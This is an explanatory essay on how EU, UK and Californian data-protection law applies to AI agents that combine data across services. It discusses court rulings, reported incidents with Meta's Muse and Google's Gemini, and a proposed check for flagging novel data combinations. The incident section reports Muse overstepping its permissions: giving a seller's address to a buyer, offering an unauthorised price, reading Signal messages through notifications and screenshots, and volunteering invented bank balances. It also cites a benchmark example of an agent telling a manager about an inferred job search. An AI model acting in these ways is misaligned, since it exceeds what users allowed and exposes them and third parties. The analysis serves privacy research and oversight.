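Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is enough. For a consumer agent, the most realistic exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement and cannot be inferred from a person's behaviour.

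The prohibition also covers sensitive information that a controller can deduce from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some people who received public funds to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation by comparing the two names. The same reasoning applies to Ana's Thursday address and her payments, which together can reveal information about her health even if neither mentions an illness.

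The deduction does not have to be certain to count as health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), customers ordered medicines through an online marketplace. The Court treated the orders as health data even though customers sometimes buy medicine for someone else, so an order did not prove that the customer was ill. Under the Court's approach, the agent's guess that Ana is in treatment is health data even if it is only 67% likely to be right. If the guess is wrong, the provider may also have broken the GDPR's separate rule that personal data must be accurate.

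Under this reading, almost every connected bank account contains special-category data, because bank statements are full of payments to clinics, churches and political parties. If users had to give explicit consent for all of it, providers might show one very long warning that everybody accepts. Yet a narrower reading would let a company avoid Article 9 by inferring an illness instead of asking about it. A better answer is to ask for explicit consent once for a specific purpose, such as making a budget from payments that may reveal health or religion, and to ask again if the purpose changes. Ana's consent to the budget would then cover reading the clinic's invoices but not telling her manager about them.

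The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) take a similar position under Convention 108+, a modernised international data-protection treaty. According to the draft, combining seemingly harmless data may amount to indirect processing of special categories of data, even if nobody meant to collect them. The suggested safeguards include strict purpose limitation and restrictions on what an agent may retrieve and pass on.

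### Who is responsible when the user gives the instructions

Ana decides to have the meeting moved, while the provider decides which model to use, what the agent remembers and how long to store the text. Both seem to have some say in the purposes and means of processing, which makes someone a controller under the GDPR. A company that handles data only on another's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties.

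The parties' roles are clearest when an organisation uses an agent for its own work. If Ana's employer installed an agent in the work chat, the employer would be the controller, and according to AEPD the company supplying the agent would normally be a processor. AEPD suggests working out each party's role by asking what it would have been without the agent. If an organisation's own agent takes over travel booking from a clerk and uses the same booking services, the organisation is doing the same processing for the same purpose. AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility onto the user as one of the threats agents bring.

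The AEPD's guidance does not cover people who use agents at home, and their case is harder. The provider of a consumer agent is probably a controller for much of what the agent does, because it makes substantial decisions about the means of processing. It chose a design in which a model selects the data sources, and it usually sets the rules on memory and retention as well. One view is that the provider only supplies a tool, like a company that rents out a word processor, and that the user is responsible for what the tool does. However, a word processor does not select which of the user's data to consult.

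The Court of Justice assigns responsibility separately for each processing operation. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German clothing retailer put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held that the retailer could be jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them later. On this approach, asking for a message would not make Ana responsible for the company's decision to store an inference about her treatment.

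Suppose the agent sends the longer message, which mentions Ana's health, when she only asked it to move a meeting. If the provider claims it was only her processor, it has to explain why the agent went beyond her instructions, because the GDPR treats a processor that decides on its own purposes as a controller. The provider might answer that it decided nothing because the model produced the sentence unexpectedly. Regulators are unlikely to be sympathetic. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

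Who counts as the controller remains an open question. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has called for evidence on this, as well as on security and the logging of what agents do. The responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

### When the user is exempt

The GDPR does not apply to a private person engaged in "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people would need a legal basis to keep an address book. Ana can ask her agent which relatives have birthdays in May, or whether her brother has repaid her, without having to give anyone a privacy notice.

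The Court of Justice interprets the household exemption narrowly. In 2003, it held that the exemption did not cover web pages that Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made about her colleagues, because anyone on the internet could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a homeowner's security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. The GDPR's recitals also exclude activity connected with a person's job or business from the exemption. Ana's agent is helping with a household matter when it plans a family dinner, but probably not when it searches a colleague's messages to guess whether he is looking for another job.

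The company that runs Ana's agent isn't exempt from the GDPR, even when Ana is. Under its recitals, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activity. The law can therefore protect Ana's brother from the company. If the company inferred from her email and bank records that he was in debt, it would need a legal basis for processing information about him.

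The EDPB, the board of EU data-protection regulators that succeeded the working party, addresses a similar problem in its guidance on payment services. In that guidance, a "silent party" is someone who appears in another person's transactions but is not a customer of the firm that reads them. The firm may have a legitimate interest in processing the silent party's data as far as the customer's service requires, but it may not reuse the data for its own purposes. Applied to agents, this rule would let the provider add up the transfers to Ana's brother for her budget, but not build a credit profile of him.

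If Ana ran the model on her own laptop and no company received the data, there might be no controller with duties under the GDPR. Her brother would then have to rely on her discretion, as he did before she had an agent.

### The provider's own purposes

Training a model on Ana's messages serves the provider's own purpose, not her request to move a meeting, so it needs its own justification. Regulators have been much stricter about such training than about combining data to serve the user.

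The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, is the strongest example so far. The commission is the lead GDPR regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It reported that several of these companies, which it did not name, had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After talks with the commission, they committed not to. The commission called such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR".

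People who write to someone who uses an AI agent probably don't know that the agent exists, or that it may read their messages. They can hardly object to the processing, let alone consent to it. This is a good reason to treat training on private correspondence differently from training on questions that users type to a chatbot.

The commission was slightly less absolute about health and other special-category data. It said companies may not train on them "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", and several companies have promised not to use them. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training in general. Bank records are not private communications, so the main commitment may not protect all of Ana's payments, but the concern about health data should cover those that reveal her treatment.

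The statement deals only with training. The commission did not rule on whether an agent may read a user's calendar and bank records together to answer that user's question. It said it would keep assessing other problems with agents, together with other European regulators.

Advertising is another of the provider's own purposes. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that Meta could not aggregate all the personal data it held for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The same principle would prevent a provider from using everything an agent reads for advertising. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's November report on advertising and language models, has sections on agents that act for consumers and on managing profiling, inferences and special-category data.

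In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law from that package that took effect in July 2026 amended the AI Act, not the GDPR. A separate bill would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests, where appropriate, to develop and operate AI systems. It would also add a limited exception for special-category data that remain in such systems despite efforts to keep them out. As proposed, the bill would make training easier to justify, but it would keep the five compatibility factors for an ordinary commercial change of purpose, so it would not give an agent unrestricted permission to use Ana's bank records.

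### *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*

The leading European judgment on combining one person's data across services concerns Facebook. To use the social network, people had to accept terms that let Meta collect data about their activity on its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and on outside websites and apps that used Meta's tools. The terms also let Meta link that data to their Facebook accounts. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Meta was abusing its dominant position and prohibited it from combining the data of users in Germany without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and a court in Düsseldorf referred questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2023 in case C-252/21.

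Meta argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The Court replied that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable, rather than merely useful, so that the company could not deliver the main thing it had promised without it. The Court doubted that personalised content met this test. It also doubted that a "seamless" experience across Meta's services did, because people could use Facebook without an Instagram account.

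Meta also could not rely on its legitimate interest in personalised advertising. Facebook being free did not mean that its users should reasonably expect Meta to track them across the internet for that purpose without asking.

On the remaining legal basis, consent, the Court held that users of a dominant service can still give valid consent, but that dominance makes it harder for the company to prove that they gave it freely. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the contract does not need without giving up the whole service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing. The Court also thought it appropriate for users to decide separately about data from Facebook and data from elsewhere. For Facebook, at least, this comes close to establishing in law that agreeing to a company's use of data from one service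 does not imply agreeing to its use of data from another.

Under the ruling, linking a person's visit to a dating site or a political party's website to their account can also be processing of special-category data, even if the conclusion it suggests is wrong or the company didn't want to draw it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and can't separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole block. An agent collects such a block when it copies a month of bank transactions into its context window.

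The Court's interpretation of the GDPR applies to agents, since it did not depend on Meta being a social network. But the facts are more favorable to agent providers. Facebook's users had not asked Meta to combine their browsing data with their profiles, whereas Ana connected her services herself, and many people get an agent so that it can work across accounts. Singh wanted one briefing from four inboxes. Reading them together was the main thing the product offered, and it could not have produced the briefing while keeping them separate. His briefing would probably pass the Court's necessity test.

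The test still depends on the task. If an agent can move a meeting using only the calendar and the chat, reading the bank records is at best useful, and the Court rejected usefulness as the standard. A smaller provider would also find it easier than Meta to show that users consented freely, but it would still have to offer separate choices for separate purposes.

### The Digital Markets Act

Before the Court ruled, the EU had adopted a separate rule on how the largest companies combine data. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Act lists their obligations for each designated "core platform service", such as a search engine or an operating system.

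Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent before it may:

- use data that people generate on other companies' services for advertising, where those services rely on the gatekeeper's platform;
- combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from third parties;
- use data from a core platform service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse;
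- sign users in to its other services in order to combine their data.

The gatekeeper must present a specific choice and obtain consent that meets the GDPR's standard. It cannot rely on a contract or its legitimate interests instead. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year. Here the law requires permission for the combination itself, even if the gatekeeper already holds both sets of data lawfully.

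In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking the rule. Meta had let users choose between consenting to have their data combined for personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. The Commission decided that this did not give users the required option of an equivalent service that used less of their data.

Whether Article 5(2) applies to an agent depends on who provides it and which services it connects. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was one of six companies on the Commission's first list, in September 2023. The Commission designated services including Search, YouTube and Maps, but decided not to designate Gmail. Based on that list, Google would need consent under the Act to let Gemini combine a European user's YouTube history with her email, or to bring her calendar into its AI search mode. If an agent combined only her email and calendar,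 with no data from a designated service, only the GDPR would apply.

OpenAI was not on that first list. The Act counts virtual assistants as core platform services, but the Commission did not designate any in its first round. If only Google had been designated, whether Ana had this protection would depend on whether she used Google's agent or ChatGPT, even if both combined the same data in the same way.

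Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act suits a provider's own uses of data better than the tasks a user gives an agent. A company can ask once whether it may combine video history with email for personalisation. If the company interpreted a "specific choice" as permission for every later task, a user who pressed "Yes" could end up in the same position as Ana when she connected her bank. The GDPR would still require a specific purpose, so the two laws work best together.

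### California's test of expectations

California's consumer privacy regulations allow a business to collect and use personal information for purposes consistent with what a consumer would reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. The use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Otherwise the business needs consent. The regulations give the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location.

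In California, the factors that help establish what people expect include their relationship with the business, the type of information, its source, and how clearly the business explained its plans. This resembles the European compatibility test, particularly in its attention to context. But European law also requires a legal basis for every use, including the first, while a Californian business can use data in many ways without consent if its customers would expect it.

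For Ana's message, the result would be much the same. People expect an agent with access to their bank to talk to them about money, but few would expect it to explain their medical appointments to an employer. These expectations can change if agents routinely read everything that users connect. A Californian provider could then more easily argue that everybody knows agents do this. Apthorpe identified this weakness in norms that companies help to shape. Under the GDPR, the provider would still have to show a specified purpose and a legal basis, however familiar the practice became.

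### Does this law fit agents?

Some lawyers think agents undermine the whole scheme. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen, Mark Fenwick and Paulius Jurcys argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will intend. They add that the distinction between personal and non-personal data, which determines when the law applies, breaks down in conversations where an agent draws on a lot of context.

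The first argument conflates an agent's steps with a controller's purposes. An employee who books a business trip also chooses steps that nobody predicted, such as phoning a second hotel when the first is full, but the purpose is still to book the trip. The GDPR regulates what controllers are trying to achieve and does not require them to list every step in advance.

A better version of the objection is that an agent's steps can add new data, new inferences and new recipients, which are what people want to know about when they consent. The AEPD accepts that using an agent may extend the types of data processed and introduce new purposes. It requires the controller to tell people about additional recipients and, before further processing begins, about a new purpose. For an agent that can connect to thousands of apps, this could mean a notice so long that nobody would read it, or an interruption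 at every step. The Council of Europe's draft says that purpose limitation becomes "increasingly difficult to operationalise" when systems combine data from many services, and that it can be hard to tell which of the companies involved is the controller. The draft doesn't conclude that the principle should give way, and it says that an organisation should not begin a use if an assessment shows that safeguards cannot bring it into line with the convention.

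In *The ADM moment*, Min predicts that existing privacy law will matter more for AI than statutes written specifically about AI. One of Min's examples is a set of Californian rules, enforceable from January 2027, on automated technology that businesses use for significant decisions. Businesses will have to give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome. These rules could matter a great deal if an agent screened job applicants, but moving a meeting is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

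Regulators are also acting as if the law applies, even where they have not settled how. The ICO said that its January report was not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. CNIL, the French regulator, reported in *AI and Education* that the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its meeting in Brussels in November 2026. Such resolutions do not bind companies, but they help set international standards, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

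The Irish commitments on AI training are the best evidence that the law can work. A regulator used existing rules to stop several companies from carrying out their plans. But training is easy for a regulator to find and object to, because a company decides on it centrally, writes it into its terms and applies it to millions of people.

The message to Ana's manager is harder to police. The law is fairly clear that the provider should not let her agent send it, but the agent would write it in a single conversation, and Ana might never find out. To check what happened, a regulator would need a log of what the agent read and inferred. The AEPD values such logs because they make an agent's actions traceable, but it warns that when one language model serves many tasks, its logs store the prompts and inferences from all of them. The log that could prove Ana's data was improperly combined would then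 hold her clinic payments alongside everything else the agent had handled for her.

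## What has gone wrong in released assistants

A regulator investigating the message to Ana's manager could demand the provider's logs, but users and journalists who report a real assistant's misuse of data usually have only screenshots and the company's reply. One of the most fully reported cases involves a second-hand keyboard.

### A buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, Meta's new agent, deal with the buyers. Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't know about any of this until Muse messaged him late that night.

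In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) describes in detail the message, which Robb posted as a screenshot. According to the message, the buyer arrived at around 9:15pm. The buyer messaged several times, and at 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and offered to reschedule. Robb replied that in future Muse must ask him before arranging any pickup.

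A language model wrote that timeline, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

Robb had asked Muse to handle inquiries about the keyboard and had given it his building's address as the pickup location. He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without asking him each time. He says he expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) instead places the address in the Marketplace profile that Robb let Muse use, but in both accounts he had supplied it for pickups.

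David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied in general terms, saying that when Meta had investigated similar reports with users, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, cautioned that the screenshots could not settle the dispute, because Muse might have done exactly what Robb had authorised.

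Robb then reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton announced that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb complained that the permission let the agent share his address and arrange a visit without asking him to confirm. He says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

### What "Allow Always" allowed

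Meta and Robb can both be right, because Meta checked whether Muse had stayed within the setting, while Robb objected to how much the setting allowed. If consent covers only what a user intends to allow, and Robb's account of what he expected is accurate, then he had not consented to the visit.

Dougherty's evidence test is harder to apply. Robb entered an address for pickups, asked an agent to deal with buyers, and told it to send messages without checking. Someone defending Meta could fairly argue that he should have expected a buyer to get the address. A friend with the same instructions might well have given it to a serious buyer, but would first have asked Robb when he would be home, since a pickup can't succeed if nobody is there. Sending a stranger to someone's home at night is also risky enough that Muse should have asked, even if "Allow Always" seemed to cover it.

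In terms of contextual integrity, the fault was in the transmission principle. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information were all normal, since sellers often give buyers their addresses. But a seller normally does this after choosing a buyer and a time, and Robb had chosen neither. Muse had a permission but interpreted it too broadly.

This was only partly a combination across services. Robb supplied his address to set a pickup location, and Muse used it to negotiate with strangers, but both functions belonged to Marketplace. No published account describes Muse using his email, bank or health data. Combining more data might even have helped. If Robb had connected a calendar that showed he was out, an agent that checked it could have avoided telling the buyer he was home.

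Meta describes separate checks for some steps, such as sending email and making purchases, based on the type of action. Robb had waived the check on Marketplace replies, and the waiver covered both a reply about the keyboard's condition and one containing his home address.

Muse made a simpler mistake with another item Robb was selling. It apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Robb had expressly ruled this out, so "Allow Always" can't be read as permitting it. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment.

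Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again. Disconnecting an agent has limited effect on data it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read its whole transaction history in less than a second, and that there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

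### Private messages without a connector

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, though he had not given it that access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in". A user would have to turn on both an Apple security setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had turned on neither.

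In November, a Reuters investigation found another way for Muse to reach private messages. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose phone showed a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In an internal post, the employee called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps.

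Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce the access. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from push notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both times it bypassed Meta's own connector tool and relied on permissions the testers had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

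Muse could read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent that can read notifications or the screen can read the message then.

The laptop test suggests how Aten and Stone could both have been telling the truth. Stone described the permissions the Messages connector needs, but an agent that reads the screen doesn't need that connector. This is only a possible explanation, because Reuters tested Signal, while Aten had complained about Messages.

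Whether the employee had consented depends partly on what happened when she set up Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Meta's spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). On a Mac, users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings page. Meta also pointed out that employees and the public use different versions of Muse.

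If the colleague was right about the default, Muse had no permission to read the notifications, and if Meta was right, the employee had granted a permission that Muse interpreted too broadly. When a user lets an agent see her screen so that it can click buttons, that doesn't justify the agent following her conversations. A user might welcome a reminder to answer her sister if she had asked the assistant to watch her messages, but this employee says she had not.

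### One permission for many services

Ana connected her calendar, bank and chat separately, so she could at least have refused one of them. Permission to read notifications doesn't offer that choice, because notifications from many apps arrive in the same place. An agent with this permission could combine a payment alert from her bank with a reminder about Thursday's appointment if her phone displayed both, even if she had refused to connect either service.

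A bank that blocks agents could have the same problem. Ma reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents access customers' accounts and act for them. This block would keep an agent from moving money, but it would not hide a payment alert on a customer's phone from the agent.

The other person in the conversation gets no permission screen. The employee's sister wrote to her on a service designed to keep messages private, but Muse works from a Meta cloud computer. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's texts also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that".

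Meta also trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. If those interactions include text that Muse takes from notifications, the sister's words could become training data. She could reasonably object, since she never used Muse. Several technology companies have since promised the Irish regulator not to train on private messages that agents extract, but the regulator did not name the companies.

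Other companies have started to close these routes. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for the Mac because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". In November it changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data. That month Signal updated its iPhone and Android apps to curb agents' access to private chats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the update as a useful new barrier. It is on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*), so it protects people who never thought about notifications when they installed an agent, but Signal can set such a default only for its own app.

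### Bank balances from nowhere

Another Meta employee used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. In one of these chats in November, Muse added a line listing a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He wrote to colleagues that he had never shared his bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and that he was afraid it was sending him somebody else's information.

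Muse also surprised colleagues with messages about childcare they had not requested and products they had not ordered. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one employee received an offer to contact a seller about a coffee table, in an exchange the employee called "not my conversation". The message made staff worry that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

Meta says that the model made up, or hallucinated, many of these messages and that the company has already dealt with them. A member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to respond by inventing news, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not identify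 who confirmed them, so the question is better treated as open.

The employee could not tell whether the balances belonged to another customer or Muse had invented them. A balance given to the cent looks like a bank record, but a language model can produce one as easily as a round number. If the balances belonged to another customer, Muse sent financial data to the wrong person, and nothing either person had agreed to could excuse it. If Muse invented them, it disclosed no one's bank data, and the problem was closer to what Solove calls distortion.

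The explanation about built-in prompts is troubling even if every figure was false. The employee's request for tide times gave Muse no reason to mention money. When an agent has to find something to say between tasks, no request limits which data it uses. If this employee had connected his bank, the same prompts could have led Muse to put his real balance into a chat about fishing.

A correct inference can also be unwelcome. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) describes an early test in which Muse used an Amazon shipping address to work out where a user's family lived. This is closer to Ana's case than the keyboard sale is, because the agent learned something new from an account the user had connected for other reasons.

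### Google's use of personal email and files

People disagree mainly about what Google does with data after Gemini has used it. Users can type @Gmail or @Drive to tell Gemini where to look. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026) relays tests from a GitHub software project in which Gemini searched personal accounts without these tags. A casual question could lead Gemini to retrieve nothing, a summary, or the full text of an email or document.

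Google's terms are consistent with those tests. They allow Gemini to answer a prompt using summaries and excerpts from relevant emails, files and transactions. This is reasonable, because a person who asks what to pack for a trip may be glad that Gemini found the hotel booking, and would find it tedious to name the right app every time.

The same terms allow human review and, when the Keep Activity setting is on, training on the excerpts that Gemini used. An excerpt may reproduce a short email in full, or any email or file that is "particularly relevant" to the prompt, so Google may be most likely to copy in full the emails that best answer a question. If Ana asked Gemini when she was free in March, it could retrieve a two-line confirmation from her clinic. She might see only a list of free dates, while Google kept the email's full text as part of her activity.

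O'Shei claims that Google reversed an earlier policy. He says Google promised in 2023 that human reviewers would never see personal documents and emails, and now warns people not to connect Gmail or Drive if they hold confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google's current help page confirms that it allows human review but describes only the present rules, so the claim of a reversal rests on O'Shei and the project he cites.

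If he is right, the consent of people who connected Gmail while the promise was in force would not cover the new use. They agreed to let an assistant read their email on the understanding that no person would. The connection would keep working after Google withdrew that promise, and a user who never reread the help pages would have no reason to disconnect.

O'Shei adds that automated filters often fail to remove details such as booking codes and account numbers before people see the text, but gives no figures. He also says that business customers have contracts forbidding both human review and training. If so, an employee's work email would have better protection than their private email, which is more likely to contain letters from a clinic.

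He goes too far in calling every connected folder "an active privacy exposure", because he doesn't separate the assistant retrieving data from the provider reviewing it. People who connect an inbox usually want the assistant to read it. The likely failure here is that the provider reviews the data or trains on it, which can happen even when Gemini's answer is accurate and only the user sees it.

### What the reports say about frequency

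Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, many from a group where Meta employees are supposed to report problems. An unknown number of employees wrote the posts, and some were using versions that the public never had. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads, and about a quarter of the people who have set up accounts return each day, but these figures don't show how many tasks Muse carried out or how much data people connected.

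Testers reproduced the access to Signal, which is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints because it shows that Muse could reach Signal this way with ordinary permissions. It doesn't show how often Muse read messages unasked. The testers told Muse to look at Signal, whereas the employee received her reminder without asking for anything.

Meta calls the examples "isolated incidents". It has far better data than any journalist, but it has not published how many similar complaints it received or how many actions it reviewed. Singleton's first reply to Robb mentioned earlier investigations of "similar reports", so Robb's was not the only complaint, even in the month Muse launched.

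Public reports are also more likely to cover failures that users can see. Robb found out because a stranger came to his building, and he had an audience to tell. The employee found out because Muse mentioned her sister. If an agent had matched Robb's address with his health records and stored the result without telling him, he would have had no visible evidence to share.

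## How an agent can recognise a novel combination

If an agent combines data from two services without telling the user, only the agent or the software around it can detect this, and one of them must do so before the agent acts. This requires a way to tell which combinations the user has already allowed.

A combination is novel if nothing the user has asked for or approved covers it. To check this, a program needs a standard way to describe a use of data, which can be assembled from existing work. Contextual integrity describes a flow of data partly by its recipient and the type of information. Data-protection law limits what a company may use data for and how long it may keep it, and security researchers track the sources behind a program's output. Together, these parts give a definition that software could apply, but it is not an established standard.

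### A definition and a check

Describe each use *u* by five entries: its sources S, the information types T that it involves or reveals, its purpose p, its recipients R, and the time k for which anyone keeps the result. Let A be the set of approved uses, described in the same way except that each may allow a range of purposes P. Then:

u is novel ⇔ |Sᵤ| ≥ 2, and no a ∈ A satisfies Sᵤ ⊆ Sₐ, Tᵤ ⊆ Tₐ, pᵤ ∈ Pₐ, Rᵤ ⊆ Rₐ and kᵤ ≤ kₐ

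The set A contains the user's standing rules and earlier approvals. It also contains whatever the current request needs, which Kochar and colleagues propose treating as implicitly allowed. A single approved use must cover all five entries. Otherwise a program could combine permission to read Ana's bank records for a budget with permission to message her manager about meetings, and treat the result as permission to message her manager about her bank records.

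The information types must include what the result reveals as well as what the records state. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". It infers that the user may be looking for another job and says so in a report to the user's manager. None of the four records mentions a job search, so a program that checked only the record types would miss this inference.

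Before the agent saves a note, sends a message or acts on an inference, the check runs as follows:

1. List the services behind the result. If there is only one, this check does not apply.
2. List the types of information in the result, including anything the recipient could work out from it.
3. State the purpose, the recipients and how long anyone will keep the result.
4. Look for one approved use that covers all of these entries.
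5. If there is none, remove whatever the task doesn't need and check again. If the use is still novel, hold it back or ask the user.

Ana asked only to move her Thursday meeting. The table shows four things her agent might do.

| Use | Sources | Types | Purpose | Recipients | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for Friday | Calendar, chat | Free times | Move the meeting | Manager | In the chat | Covered |
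| Ask for Friday and mention the clinic | Calendar, chat, bank | Free times, health | Move the meeting | Manager | In the chat | Novel |
| Infer treatment and ask for Fridays until March | Calendar, chat, bank | Free times, health | Move several meetings | Manager; provider for the inference | In the chat; inference until the task ends | Novel |
| Save a note that Ana is in treatment | Calendar, bank | Health | Possible later tasks | Provider | Until deleted | Novel |

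Without the bank data, the message about the clinic becomes the plain request for Friday, so the agent can finish the task without interrupting Ana. The check also flags the private inference, whether or not it would wrong her. She never asked the agent to use her bank records for meetings, or to rearrange meetings until March.

The check flags some harmless uses. If an agent notices that Ana's flight leaves during a dentist's appointment, it has combined data from two services without being asked, but a rule that blocked the warning would be silly. Ana could approve all warnings about clashing plans at once, so that the check doesn't flag later ones. The check would also flag the first warning about the invoice with the fraudster's account number, although Ana would want to hear about it.

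The more finely a developer divides information types, the more combinations the agent will flag as new. If payments to bakeries and supermarkets are different types, almost every errand looks new. If all payments are "financial data", permission to make a budget from grocery bills will also cover clinic bills that start arriving later.

The check also misses some combinations. Ana's inbox alone might contain both an appointment reminder and an invoice from the clinic, and the check wouldn't start if an agent joined them, because they came from one service. It wouldn't have started for Robb either, because his address and his replies to buyers were both in Marketplace. A developer could count each email sender as a separate source, but this would produce more flags. A broad approval, such as permission to use anything for scheduling, leaves the program to rely on the other entries. If the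 agent tells the manager about Thursdays and the personnel department about fertility insurance, each message can pass the check on its own, unless the program also counts what the agent has already told other people.

### Reasoning about norms before acting

A program can compare these entries only after they are filled in, and filling them in takes judgement, such as recognising that a street address and some payments together amount to health information. One family of methods uses a language model to make that judgement.

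In early work from 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind applied contextual integrity to assistants that fill in forms. A supervising model had to approve each requested field before the assistant filled it. This method suits forms because they list the information required, but a chat message to a manager has no such list.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two later approaches. One, PrivacyChecker, is a set of instructions that makes the model list each planned flow of information, using the theory's five parameters, and decide whether to allow it. On PrivacyLens, a set of test tasks with sensitive facts in the background, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. Microsoft then turned the tasks into live ones using tools such as Gmail and Notion. When a task used two tools, OpenAI's o3 leaked 24.3% of the time with an ordinary privacy prompt and 6.7%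 with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%. The models are old now, but PrivacyChecker's weaker protection with three tools is discouraging for agents that connect to many more.

Microsoft's other approach trains the model. Asking models to work out which facts a task needed reduced leaks in three of four small models, but it could also make them too cautious. Mistral-7B's leak rate fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing the task using only appropriate information, raised helpfulness to 1.84 with a leak rate of 31.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate started at 18.2% and did not improve with either method.

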